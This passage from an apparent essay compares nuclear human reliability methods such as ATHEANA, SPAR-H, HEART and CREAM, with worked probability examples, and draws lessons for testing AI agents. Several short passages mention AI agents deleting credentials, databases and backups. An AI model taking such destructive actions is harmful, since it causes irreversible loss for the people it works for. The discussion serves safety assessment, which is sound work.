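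The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer IDHEAS methods deal with decisions much more directly than THERP does. In the 2022 version for assessing events, analysts divide a human action into critical tasks. Each task can fail at detection, understanding, decision-making, execution, or coordination between teams. The probability of failing the whole action is 1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t), where *P*c is the chance of any of these failures and *P*t is the chance that time runs out. The commission used most of its IDHEAS-DATA collection to develop this version, so the method also has a broader basis in data than THERP.

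The analysis still begins with what the crew is supposed to do. The general IDHEAS guidance from 2021 defines important human actions as those that NRC analysts expect personnel will need to perform to keep the plant safe. The version for reactors at power models errors that trained crews make while "performing required responses", in the NRC's words. The 2022 method recognises that people in unfamiliar situations are more likely to act outside the procedures, but an analyst must still identify such an action before estimating its probability. Decision errors have become easier to model since 2008, but a comprehensive search for unrequired actions is still not routine.

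### Which difficulties AI agents share

An AI agent's possible wrong actions are at least as open-ended as an operator's, and the harmful ones also tend to follow from decisions, as the deletion of the credentials did. Small changes in context matter as much for agents as for operators, as with the consent passage in Qu and colleagues' experiment.

Data are much less of a problem with AI agents, because a developer can rerun the same situation thousands of times. If the software resets the agent each time, the agent won't learn from earlier runs as a crew would. The developer can also count decisions directly, instead of borrowing error rates for slips and hoping they apply to decisions. To measure the effect of a misleading file name, the developer can change the name and run the test again.

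Repetition helps even though the list of possible actions is open-ended. A developer can run the agent repeatedly, compare the files and settings before and after each run, and count any damage, including kinds nobody had thought of. This requires a reliable way to recognise harm, and a subtle change to a security setting is harder to recognise than a missing file.

But repeating a test doesn't create the situations in which an agent might do harm. Running an agent thousands of times in a folder with no valuable files won't show how often it would delete valuable files. Relying on such a test would be the same mistake as assuming that the pressure gauge works.

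Recovery may also be harder for agents than for reactor crews. Dougherty estimates that after a small loss of coolant like the one at Fort Calhoun, the core would take several hours to melt, which leaves time for new alarms to reveal the mistake and for the crew to restart the pumps. An agent can delete a database and its backup in seconds. Allowing for later correction, as nuclear methods do, would make sense for an agent only if something could still stop or reverse the action, such as a delay before deletion or a backup that the agent can't reach.

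## ATHEANA: searching for situations that make a wrong action likely

Analysts making first-generation estimates usually assume that the instruments work and the procedure fits the accident. Analysts who use ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) look for accidents where this isn't true. They search for circumstances that would lead competent staff to do the wrong thing, then estimate how often those circumstances arise and how often staff would err in them.

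The NRC sponsored ATHEANA. *A Technique for Human Error Analysis (ATHEANA)*, by Cooper, Ramey-Smith and colleagues, describes the first version, from 1996, and a trial of it on one accident at one plant. The NRC's 2000 report, *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis*, gives the fullest account. The NRC's 2007 *ATHEANA User's Guide* is a simpler version with a revised way of estimating probabilities.

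### Searching for the misleading accident

The analysts begin with a base case, the accident as the plant's staff would expect it to unfold. They plot how pressures, temperatures and water levels should change, and note what the crew should do at each point. In one published example, the base case is a small leak of reactor coolant from a broken pipe.

Next the analysts choose an unsafe action, something the staff do or fail to do that leaves the plant less safe. In the leak example, it is stopping safety injection. They find these actions by starting with the functions that protect the core and working out how staff could disable them, such as by turning off a running pump or blocking an automatic start signal. This keeps the search manageable, because a plant has a limited number of protective functions and an act matters to the risk study only if it disables one of them.

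Analysts then look for weaknesses in what operators know and expect. Operators follow informal rules, such as "protect the pumps", that are usually right but could be harmful in an unusual accident.

The search for deviations from the base case comes next, in four passes. The analysts vary how the accident starts and develops, check which rules would mislead a crew in each variant, look for failures in supporting systems, and consider which habits of operators could lead to the unsafe action. Reer gives the results for the leak:

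- **Broken pipe.** The analysts thought a break would mislead the crew if it was in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, or in the pipe that joins it to the reactor. They put this at 1 in 10 breaks, and the chance that a misled crew would stop injection at 1 in 10. The error probability is therefore 0.01.
- **Safety valve stuck open.** They judged that every leak of this kind would be misleading, so the error probability is 0.1.
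- **Relief valve with a broken disk.** The disk comes off its stem and lodges where water can still escape, while the control panel shows the valve as closed. This happens in only 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 leaks through that valve, so the error probability is at most 0.0001.

Analysts who considered only the broken pipe would have missed a type of leak in which the error is ten times as likely.

If a variant doesn't seem misleading enough, the analysts can add complications, such as further equipment failures, false readings or a heavy workload. Each one makes the error more likely but the situation rarer, so the NRC advises adding few and preferring those that follow from conditions already in the scenario. For example, adding two gauge failures with a shared cause lowers the scenario's probability much less than adding two independent ones. The resulting combination of plant conditions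 and performance-shaping factors is called the error-forcing context.

Finally, the analysts consider recovery by working out what the crew would have to do to reverse the error, how much time it would have, which new alarms would sound and who else could help. They also judge whether the new evidence would be strong enough to correct the crew's mistaken belief. Operators may put off a drastic remedy if a repair seems nearly finished. The NRC cites the 1985 loss of feedwater at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio as an example.

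### Multiplying the context by the error

The probability of the whole event, given the accident, is

P(event) = Σ P(context) × P(unsafe action | context) × P(no recovery),

where the sum runs over all the contexts the analysts have found, and the last factor applies to the context and action in question. Some ATHEANA documents omit this factor because they define the event as an error that nobody corrects.

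The first two factors correspond to the exposure and the conditional rate in the earlier example of an agent that deletes valuable files.

Reer reports two worked examples that give very different results. In the first, a plant has lost its main supply of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor through the steam generators. The crew cuts back the backup supply because they are worried about cooling the reactor too quickly. In the second, from a Japanese trial of the method, a tube in a steam generator has burst and the backup feedwater has failed. The crew is using feed-and-bleed cooling, pumping water into the reactor and letting it out through a relief valve. They then close the valve because of a faulty level gauge.

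| | Cutting back feedwater | Closing the relief valve |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Worry about overcooling (0.1) and failure of several level gauges (10⁻⁶) | Failure of one of three level gauges |
| P(context) | 10⁻⁷ | 8.79 × 10⁻² |
| P(unsafe action given context) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability before recovery | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻² |
| P(no recovery) | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Probability after recovery | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |

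Before recovery is counted, the second error is about 880,000 times as likely as the first. The whole difference comes from the contexts, because in both cases the analysts assumed that half of the misled crews would err. A context's probability depends heavily on which gauges must fail before a crew is misled. For another error in the Japanese trial, the analysts required all four gauges to fail, and the context's probability fell to 1.67 × 10⁻⁵.

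Reer compares the relief valve result with the British first-generation estimate of 0.02 for the same kind of error. The British analysts had not explicitly modelled a false level reading. Judging by the Japanese figure of 0.044, this one context could contribute at least as much to the error probability as everything the British analysts included.

### Asking a panel for the conditional probability

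The probability of the unsafe action in a given context was the hardest factor to estimate. At first, analysts took it from older methods or judged it directly. ATHEANA's developers came to think that the older methods couldn't properly use the detail from the search, and replaced them with a panel of experts. John Forester and six colleagues described the procedure in a paper, which Jain (2004) circulated to the NRC's reactor safety advisers in *Status Report for the ACRS Joint Subcommittees*.

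The panel should include people who train operators, people who run the plant, and specialists in risk and human reliability. A facilitator describes the accident, the unsafe action and the context, and the panel checks this description against a list of about 50 possible influences to see whether anything is missing. The members then discuss how clearly the plant's behaviour would show what was wrong, and whether the procedures would lead a crew to the right action even if the crew never understood the accident.

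Each member then works alone on a probability distribution for the unsafe action. They start with the worst credible case, such as the weakest crew on shift in the middle of the night, and use its error probability as the 99th percentile. The best case gives the 1st percentile. They then fill in the median and the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles. To make the numbers less abstract, they imagine how many crews out of 10, 100 or 1,000 would make the error. The facilitator also offers reference points, from 0.5 for a likely error to 0.001 for an extremely unlikely one.

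The experts show each other their curves, explain the evidence behind them and work towards a single distribution that everyone accepts. They don't average the curves, because the developers concluded that no available formula for combining them dealt properly with the overlap in what the experts know.

Several parts of the procedure guard against known biases:

- **Anchoring.** People stay close to the first number they consider, even an arbitrary one, so the panel estimates the extremes before the middle.
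- **Overconfidence.** A range that should contain the true value 98% of the time misses it in about half of cases. The facilitator therefore tests each curve, for instance by asking whether the true value is equally likely to lie inside or outside the middle half.
- **Memorable cases.** Events that come easily to mind seem more common than they are, and an expert who hasn't seen something in 20 years may treat it as impossible. Members have to present evidence, not just an opinion.
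- **Deference.** A forceful colleague can sway the group, so members write down their estimates before the discussion, and nobody may simply give in to an unsupported view.

The developers used this approach in risk studies of three plants and found that panel members gave fairly consistent estimates and agreed easily. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because the developers had no observed error rates to compare with the estimates. They also point out that experienced weather forecasters give well-calibrated probabilities, but forecasters soon learn whether it rained, while operator trainers hardly ever see a real accident of the kind they are judging.

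The developers acknowledged that turning a description directly into a probability would always have limitations. They proposed a library of earlier estimates and experimental results as reference points for new cases, but in 2004 they had only begun to collect entries.

For an AI agent, repeated test runs could replace the panel, but they wouldn't give the probability of the context.

### Objections to ATHEANA

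In the feedwater example, the analysts included only one context, with a probability of 10⁻⁷. Reer points out that they were in effect assuming a negligible chance of error in the other 99.99999% of such accidents, which would be hard to defend to a regulator. Operators at Davis-Besse and at the Trojan plant in Oregon had degraded the same kind of cooling when level gauges were available. If crews made the error once in a million ordinary cases, those cases would contribute 10⁻⁶, or 20 times the published estimate before recovery.

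Adding conditions to a context can make this problem worse. Suppose a faulty gauge leads crews to err 30% of the time at night and 15% by day, and a third of accidents happen at night. The overall error rate is 20%. If an analyst adds "at night" to the context, the error rate in that context is 30%, but the analysis counts only half of the errors.

ATHEANA's developers had faced a similar question in June 1998, when four outside specialists reviewed a draft of the method in Seattle. In *Discussion of Comments from a Peer Review*, Forester, Ramey-Smith and colleagues replied that the search targeted situations where error is much more likely than usual, and that analysts could use existing methods for other situations. The 2004 paper on expert panels calls for a wider range of contexts, including nearly normal ones. A plant has thousands of components, so several have probably failed on any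 given day.

Dougherty instead complained that the 1996 version gave too little weight to everything that could correct an error. Cooper and colleagues' trial case was a small leak in which false readings lead the crew to stop safety injection. They estimated that this would damage the core 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, often enough to dominate most plants' risk studies. Dougherty's estimate was 600 times lower, entirely because of one factor.

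| | Cooper and colleagues | Dougherty |
|---|---|---|
| Small leaks per year | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| False water level | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pressure gauges stuck high | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Crew stops injection and nobody corrects it | 0.15 | 0.00025 |
| Core damage per year | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Dougherty started with an error probability of 0.032, based on INTENT, and multiplied it by 6 because the accident happens in the early morning. He then multiplied by 0.5 for the chance that the shift's technical adviser fails to correct the error. Finally, he multiplied by 0.14, THERP's approximate value for moderate dependence, three times to account for the support centre. This group of specialists and managers, called in from home, gets several chances to notice the error as new alarms arrive over the following hours.

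Dougherty is right that a crew would probably not persist for hours without anyone objecting. But his figure is sensitive to how much dependence he assumes, because all three factors of 0.14 concern the same support centre. If the centre accepted the crew's account at first, it might be slow to abandon it. Replacing the last two factors with 0.5, for high dependence, would raise the result to about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, 13 times his estimate.

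He also objected to the term "error-forcing". If circumstances force an action, the operator has no chance of success, so it makes no sense to call the action an error. The analysts don't take the term literally, since the conditional probabilities in their published examples are between 0.1 and 0.5.

The 1998 reviewers praised ATHEANA for addressing errors of commission more thoroughly than any other published method, and for explaining why an error might happen, which helps a plant prevent it. But they considered its numerical estimates poorly supported and too dependent on expert judgement, so different teams might get different answers. One reviewer also doubted that even a good team would think of the subtlest combinations of plant conditions, which might be the most dangerous.

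Forester and colleagues accepted many of these criticisms and agreed that later versions had to deal better with recovery and dependence. They rejected one suggestion, to add tables showing how much each condition raises the error rate, because they thought conditions act in combination and such tables would miss the combined effects. For example, a heavy workload may make little difference to a crew that trusts its procedures and works through them steadily.

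The reviewers also found the method cumbersome and presumably very expensive. One said that even an excellent method has little value if nobody uses it. The guidance for the search for contexts alone takes up about 70 pages, and the analyses of the feedwater and leak examples each take dozens more. Reer worries that busy analysts would take shortcuts, such as considering only instrument failures. The 2007 user's guide was partly a response to the amount of work required, and it advises on when ATHEANA is worth using.

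### MERMOS: many routes and an allowance for the unimagined

Analysts who use EDF's method, MERMOS, try to find as many ways to fail as they can. They start with something the crew must achieve, such as keeping the safety injection pumps on during the first hour of a leak. For each way of failing, they ask what the crew must have been trying to do, and then what circumstances would explain that aim.

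Reer reproduces two routes for this example. In one, an operator stops the pumps by accident, and a false reading makes it look as if the reactor has enough water. The supervisor and the safety engineer see the same reading, so nobody restarts the pumps. In the other, the crew believes there is enough water and sees the pressure rising sharply in the containment building around the reactor. They switch the pumps off on purpose to reduce the flow through the leak, and the safety engineer is either absent or agrees with them.

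The analysts give each element of a route a probability between 0.01 and 1. They multiply the elements within a route and add up the routes:

P(failure) ≈ P(residual) + (*p*₁₁ × *p*₁₂ × …) + (*p*₂₁ × *p*₂₂ × …) + …

The residual, between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, covers failures nobody has imagined. It prevents analysts from reporting a negligible risk merely because they found only far-fetched routes to failure. Even the smallest residual is 600 times ATHEANA's estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for cutting back feedwater.

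Little direct evidence supports the size of the residual. EDF's experts chose the range guided by the values in the company's previous method. Reer considers the range reasonable but notes that a particular value is harder to justify than the claim that a residual exists. The probabilities within the routes also come from direct judgement, although some elements, such as an operator accidentally stopping the pumps, may need separate analysis. Reer found no fully documented MERMOS analysis in the published literature, so outsiders could not check how well the method works in practice.

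### MDTA: how a crew could mistake one accident for another

MDTA (misdiagnosis tree analysis) is a narrower search. Analysts go through each decision point in the emergency procedure and ask how a crew could take the wrong branch. They consider three causes: the plant behaves as it would in a different accident, an instrument fails, or an operator misses information or misinterprets a rule.

In the published example, the crew mistakes a small coolant leak for an excessive demand for steam, and therefore stops safety injection. The main route to this misdiagnosis has three elements:

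- In two-thirds of small leaks (0.667), the water stays far enough below its boiling point to satisfy the procedure's test.
- The pressure in the steam generators falls, which is certain in these leaks while injection is working.
- The crew misinterprets a rule about pressure in the containment. The rule combines "not" with "and", and the method gives such rules an error probability of 0.006.

The product is 0.004, and a second route brings the total to 0.00644. The analysts assume that a crew with the wrong diagnosis always stops injection. They then allow two chances for correction. The procedure fails to prompt a correction 20% of the time and the technical adviser's independent check fails 10% of the time, so the error persists in 2% of cases. With 0.003 small leaks a year, the result is

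0.003 × 0.00644 × 0.02 = 3.86 × 10⁻⁷ core damage events per year,

or about one in 2.6 million years. This is the largest branch of the event tree. Three smaller branches that also begin with a misdiagnosis bring the total to 4.0 × 10⁻⁷.

The context here is ordinary, since most small leaks pass the first two tests. The analysis therefore avoids Reer's objection to ATHEANA's feedwater example. But it depends heavily on the probabilities for misinterpreting rules and missing information. Without them, the estimated chance of this misdiagnosis would fall by 96%, from 0.00644 to 0.000268. Those probabilities come from expert judgement and from another method that appears to rely on THERP, so it is again unclear whether they apply to decisions. The analysts also treated misreadings of different rules as independent, which could make the estimate too low.

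### CESA: a systematic search and a scale based on past events

The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland developed CESA (Commission Errors Search and Assessment) to identify errors of commission and decide which ones deserve attention. Analysts used it to find the four errors in the Swiss pilot study discussed earlier, but took the probabilities from THERP.

The institute later added its own method of estimation, CESA-Q, which Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang (2014), in *Quantification of Bayesian Belief Net Relationships for HRA from Operational Event Analyses*, describe. It applies to deliberate actions that the crew doesn't realise are wrong. The analyst first decides which of four kinds of situation could motivate the error:

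- a reading or instruction is misleading
- an exceptional condition makes a normally correct response wrong
- a distracting signal suggests an inappropriate action
- breaking a precautionary safety rule offers a tempting benefit

The analyst then considers eight factors that make the situation more or less dangerous. Four are about checking, including whether anything prompts the crew to check and how difficult checking would be. The others are time pressure, how beneficial the action appears, how damaging it appears, and whether a colleague might intervene. The analyst summarizes the overall assessment as an index *i* from 0 to 5, and the probability of the error is exp(−1.315*i*). The constant comes from a statistical analysis of past events.

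| Pressure towards the error | Index | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | 0 | 1 |
| Very high | 1 | 0.27 |
| High | 2 | 0.072 |
| Low | 3 | 0.019 |
| Very low | 4 | 0.0052 |
| None | 5 | 0.0014 |

The analyst applies this scale to the nominal context first. If the error matters enough to the plant's risk, the analyst then looks for worse variants of that context and estimates how likely each one is and the chance of error in it. The nominal context always gets its own estimate, which is never below 0.0014 before recovery. Doing the work in two stages also reduces it, because most errors may not need the second.

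CESA-Q uses a database of 26 real events. In the original version, the analyst looked for the event most similar to the new case and adjusted its probability by judgement. Close matches were rare, so Podofillini and colleagues built a model that calculates the probability from the analyst's ratings of the eight factors. They compared its results with the same 26 events they had used to build it, and acknowledged that this does not validate the model. All 26 events involved errors of commission, so the database doesn't show how often crews in similar situations did the right thing.

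## CREAM, HEART and SPAR-H: adjusting a base rate for working conditions

An ATHEANA search requires a panel of experts and a lot of time. Many analysts use a quicker approach. They start with a base error rate for a broad kind of task and adjust it for performance-shaping factors such as stress, poor instructions or lack of time. THERP includes a few such adjustments, like doubling a rate for stress, but in HEART, SPAR-H and CREAM they determine most of the result.

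### HEART: a nominal rate times each bad condition

J. C. Williams introduced HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) in the mid-1980s. The analyst chooses the generic task most like the job in question and looks up its nominal error rate. HEART also lists 38 error-producing conditions, each with a maximum effect, which is the most it could multiply the error rate. The analyst judges what proportion of that maximum applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates

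HEP = nominal value × Π[(effect − 1) × assessed proportion + 1].

In a common teaching example, an inexperienced operator has to isolate a bypass route at a plant that may be about to close. The nominal value for this type of task is 0.003.

| Condition | Maximum effect | Assessed proportion | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Technique opposite to the familiar one | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
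| Misjudging the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

The multipliers come to about 90, so the HEP is 0.27. An analyst who put every proportion 0.2 lower would get 0.12.

The British estimate of 0.02 for stopping emergency cooling through the relief valve came from HEART. Reer gives the starting value as 0.003, so unfamiliarity and conflicting objectives together raised it almost sevenfold.

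### SPAR-H: two base rates and eight factors

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) began in 1995 as a simplification of THERP for the NRC's risk analysts. It has only two base rates, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst multiplies the base rate by a number for each of eight factors. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) lists the multipliers from the 2005 version. Where the table has two numbers, the first is for diagnosis and the second for action.

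| Factor | Adverse levels | Favourable levels |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate 10; inadequate, error certain | Extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 |
| Stress | High 2; extreme 5 | None |
| Complexity | Moderate 2; high 5 | Obvious diagnosis 0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low 10 / 3 | High 0.5 |
| Procedures | Poor 5; incomplete 20; missing 50 | Based on symptoms 0.5 (diagnosis only) |
| Ergonomics and interface | Poor 10; missing or misleading 50 | Good 0.5 |
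| Fitness for duty | Degraded 5; unfit, error certain | None |
| Work processes | Poor 2 / 5 | Good 0.8 / 0.5 |

Several adverse factors can push the product above one, which is impossible for a probability. A highly complex diagnosis (5) with a poor procedure (5) and a poor interface (10) would have an HEP of 0.01 × 250 = 2.5. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction. If *p* is the base rate and *k* the product of the multipliers,

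HEP = *pk*/(*p*(*k* − 1) + 1),

which gives 0.72 in this case.

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error, *p*/(1 − *p*), by *k* instead of multiplying the probability. Odds have no upper limit, so the probability never reaches one. When *p* and *pk* are both small, the two calculations give nearly the same answer.

Because the correction starts only at the third adverse factor, adding that factor can lower the HEP when it should raise it. A moderately complex diagnosis with no procedure has an HEP of 0.01 × 2 × 50 = 1. If the crew is also under high stress, the correction applies and the HEP falls to 0.67. Using the odds formula every time would avoid this.

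### CREAM: nine conditions and thirteen kinds of failure

Erik Hollnagel published CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method) in 1998. It has a basic version for screening and an extended version for detailed work. In both, the analyst rates nine "common performance conditions". *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability* (Bedford and Bayley, 2008) reproduces the ratings.

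| Condition | Improves reliability | Reduces reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Very efficient | Inefficient or deficient |
| Working conditions | Advantageous | Incompatible |
| Interface and operational support | Supportive | Inappropriate |
| Procedures and plans | Appropriate | Inappropriate |
| Simultaneous goals | – | More than capacity |
| Available time | Adequate | Continuously inadequate |
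| Time of day | – | Night |
| Training and expertise | Adequate, with high experience | Inadequate |
| Crew collaboration | Very efficient | Deficient |

Ratings in between, such as "tolerable" for the interface, have no significant effect.

In the basic version, the analyst adjusts the ratings of some conditions for the influence of others, then counts the conditions that improve reliability and those that reduce it. A chart converts the two counts into one of four control modes, which describe how much control the operator has over the situation. Each mode has a range of error probabilities. Bedford and Bayley worked out how many of the 31,104 possible combinations of ratings lead to each mode.

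| Control mode | How the operator chooses the next action | Error probability | Share of combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | Haphazardly | 0.1 to 1 | 7% |
| Opportunistic | From habit or superficial features | 0.01 to 0.5 | 37% |
| Tactical | By following a known procedure, with some deviations | 0.001 to 0.1 | 52% |
| Strategic | With time to consider wider goals | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.01 | 4% |

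The task doesn't affect the range, so turning a well-labelled switch and diagnosing an unusual leak get the same range if the conditions are the same.

The extended version does take account of the task. The analyst divides it into steps, decides whether each step mainly involves observation, interpretation, planning or execution, and picks the most likely of 13 failure types for it. The basic probabilities of these failures run from 5 × 10⁻⁴ for acting on the wrong object to 0.2 for a faulty diagnosis. The analyst multiplies the basic probability by a weight for each of the nine conditions. According to Reer, the total adjustment can range from 0.05 to 4,000. Bedford and Bayley calculated a higher maximum of 4,800, for execution. Multipliers of that size often give probabilities above one, and Bedford and Bayley had to cut nearly 10% of the values they generated back to one.

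The two versions often disagree. Bedford and Bayley found that all 13 extended values fell within the basic version's range for fewer than 1% of the combinations, though on average about 70% of the values did. For example, when conditions put the operator in strategic control, the basic version gives an error probability of at most 0.01, but the extended version gives values as high as 0.4. An analyst who used the basic version to choose which tasks to study more closely could therefore dismiss one that the extended version would rate as dangerous.

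Reer shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of failure type. Suppose the plant is well organised, with a supportive interface and suitable procedures, and the crew is trained but has little experience, works by day and is sometimes short of time. The weights for an interpretation failure then cancel out, leaving the basic value unchanged. That probability is 0.2 if the analyst labels the failure a "faulty diagnosis" and 0.01 if the label is "decision error". Hollnagel doesn't explain why one should be 20 times as likely as the other.

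For errors of commission, the choice between the two labels can be nearly arbitrary. An analyst could call the Fort Calhoun crew's mistake a faulty diagnosis, because they misjudged the reactor's state, or a decision error, because they chose to stop pumps that should have kept running. Rating the conditions more carefully wouldn't help, because the same weights apply to both labels.

CREAM also has the analyst count only the most likely failure type for each step. In Reer's example, a crew that could fail in two ways would have a total error probability of about 0.21. An analyst who counted only the decision error would leave out 95% of that probability. Bedford and Bayley add that the failure type that seems most likely at first may not be the most likely after the analyst applies the weights.

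Reer also points out that CREAM starts from a task the risk study has already identified, so it doesn't help find harmful acts that nobody required. Reer adds that CREAM tends to treat every failure as an omission. For example, reading the wrong gauge and reading no gauge both count as failed observation, although reading the wrong gauge might lead the operator to take an action that is worse than doing nothing.

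### Where the multipliers came from

Boring and Blackman traced most of SPAR-H's numbers back to THERP. The base rate for diagnosis is THERP's value for a control-room diagnosis within 30 minutes. The base rate for action matches several THERP entries and a 1975 reactor study's estimate of how often operators activate the wrong switch. For complexity, SPAR-H's developers used THERP's figures for simultaneous alarms, treating four alarms as moderately complex and six as highly complex.

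The match was sometimes loose. For example, the multiplier of 50 for a misleading interface comes from THERP's value for a control that works opposite to how most people expect. Turning such a control the wrong way is a slip, whereas Fort Calhoun's gauge led the crew to a wrong belief. An analyst using SPAR-H would still apply the multiplier to the crew's diagnosis and get an HEP of 0.5.

The developers mostly relied on their own judgement for conditions that improve performance, because THERP had no values for them. They also had little evidence on teamwork. In 1995 they set the multiplier for poor crew dynamics at 10, reasoning that a crew with bad communication is like one without training or procedures. They later broadened this factor into "work processes" and lowered the multiplier to 2 for diagnosis and 5 for action, based partly on HEART.

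CREAM's basic values come from THERP and other published sources, and its weights from expert judgement and a review of earlier methods, especially HEART. Reer notes that Hollnagel doesn't show how he derived particular values from these sources. Hollnagel did describe the values as first approximations meant to demonstrate the method.

These methods are partly based on each other, so agreement between them is weak evidence that any of them is right. If SPAR-H and THERP give similar estimates for a diagnosis, the reason may be that both use the same THERP table.

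Of the three methods, HEART has been checked most against outside evidence. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, acknowledge that little information on human factors was available when Williams created it. Bell, of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, compared the method with 30 years of later research and found that 32 of the 38 conditions were consistent with the original concepts and multipliers. The review added two new conditions and recommended further work on the error probabilities for the generic tasks. This supports the individual multipliers but doesn't show that an analyst can multiply five of them together.

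### Do the conditions multiply?

Multiplying is right only if each condition has the same proportional effect whatever the others are. For example, if poor training doubles the error rate when procedures are good, it must also double the rate when they are bad.

Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, interviewed eight developers and researchers of these methods for the NRC. The interviewees generally said that multiplying the effects was a historical convention, and all but one of the developers who took a position believed that the factors affect one another. The few published studies on how to combine the effects seemed to support adding them. Baweja and colleagues wanted more data before settling the question.

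The choice between adding and multiplying makes a large difference when several conditions are bad. In the HEART example, the five conditions raise the error rate by 80%, 500%, 240%, 120% and 12%. Adding these increases gives a total multiplier of 10.5 instead of 90, and an HEP of 0.03 instead of 0.27. With only one adverse condition, the two approaches give the same result.

Conditions can also overlap, so an analyst can count the same difficulty twice. Groth (2009) found factors that depend on each other in almost every published set, and the sets range from a few factors to more than 50. The 1995 version of SPAR-H, for example, had a single factor for complexity, stress and workload, with a multiplier of 5 for a highly threatening situation with adequate time. The developers later split it into separate factors and kept the 5 for both extreme stress and high complexity. An analyst who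 selects both for such a situation now multiplies by 25, although nobody had found new evidence that crews do five times worse in it. The SPAR-H guidance states that the true relationship between its eight factors is unknown.

### The same condition in different tasks

SPAR-H's multipliers are mostly the same for diagnosis and for actions such as turning a switch. The main exceptions are training, which matters more for diagnosis, and work processes, which matter more for action. Boring and Blackman attribute these differences to expert judgement.

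CREAM's weights depend more on the kind of task than SPAR-H's do. In CREAM, the quality of the organisation affects planning and execution but not observation or interpretation. SPAR-H's closest equivalent, work processes, does affect diagnosis. A badly run plant therefore makes misdiagnosis more likely under SPAR-H but not under CREAM, and neither method has data that would settle which is right.

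CREAM's conditions also affect interpretation much less than execution. The largest possible weight is 93,750 times the smallest for execution but only 2,400 times for interpretation. Bedford and Bayley conclude that CREAM needs more conditions that bear on interpretation. This gap is serious for errors of commission like those at Three Mile Island and Fort Calhoun, which began with a misinterpretation.

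### Ratings that differ between analysts

Even if the multipliers were correct, two analysts could rate the same plant differently. If one calls a procedure "poor" and the other calls it "incomplete", their SPAR-H results differ by a factor of four. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) lists inconsistency between practitioners as one of two frequent criticisms of HRA, the other being that methods produce different results because they make different assumptions. The NRC has since issued step-by-step guidance on applying SPAR-H, which can make ratings more consistent, but analysts who all follow it could still agree on a wrong number.

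### IDHEAS-ECA: documented data and a different formula

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, is the 2022 version of IDHEAS described earlier. Analysts estimate a separate probability of failure for each of the five cognitive functions, such as detection and decision-making. They consider 20 "performance-influencing factors".

Three of these factors set the base rate: whether the information is available and reliable, how complex the task is, and how familiar the scenario is. The other 17 modify it. For each function,

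HEP = [1 − Π(1 − *B*ᵢ)] × [1 + Σ(*W*ⱼ − 1)] × 1/*R*,

where the *B*ᵢ are the error probabilities from the three base factors, the *W*ⱼ are the weights of the modifying factors, and *R* is a factor for recovery.

In an invented example, an unreliable gauge has a base probability of 0.02 and an unfamiliar scenario has one of 0.01. The chance that at least one of them causes a failure is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.0298. Two other conditions have weights of 2 and 3. IDHEAS-ECA starts at 1 and adds the amount by which each weight exceeds 1, so the multiplier is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Without recovery, the HEP is 0.12. Multiplying the weights, as in SPAR-H, would give 0.18.

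Treating unreliable information as part of the base rate makes sense for errors of commission. A false reading can give a crew a reason to stop the pumps when they would otherwise have none, so its effect doesn't have to be proportional to the error rate of a crew with good instruments.

The factors in IDHEAS-ECA either have no effect or make performance worse, so a good procedure can't offset a confusing display. *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) mentions this rule because Claude Opus 4.1 broke it when applying the method to a burst steam-generator tube. Two experts found that the model had skipped required steps and mixed in terms from other methods.

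The biggest improvement over the older methods is that outsiders who doubt a base rate can look up the evidence behind it in the IDHEAS-DATA collection, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission plans to update as more data become available. They can't do this for CREAM's base rate of 0.2 for a faulty diagnosis.

The formula is less well supported than the data. Baweja and colleagues found no other method that separates base factors from modifiers in this way. Their review neither supported the distinction nor ruled it out, and they recommended experiments that vary three factors at a time.

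### Hollnagel's later view

In 2012 Hollnagel added a disclaimer to *CREAM*, an online introduction to the method, calling the method obsolete. He considered it obsolete because it focuses on how actions fail instead of how performance varies, looks only at the people in the system, and indirectly supports the idea of "error", which he considers "theoretically vacuous". He also came to regard the reliability of a person's cognitive processes as a notion that exists only because risk studies need it.

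He had been moving toward this view for years. In *The Emperor's New Clothes*, Hollnagel and Amalberti (2001) recommended avoiding the term "human error" and studying variability and control instead. Hollnagel later contrasted "Safety-I", the study of what goes wrong, with "Safety-II", the study of how everyday work usually goes right.

Other safety specialists strongly disagree. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) draws on 40 years in safety engineering to argue that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a straw man that hardly any organisation practises. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward" and says that practices of this kind have cost lives. But her argument is about how to make systems safe, and it doesn't show that CREAM's numbers are right.

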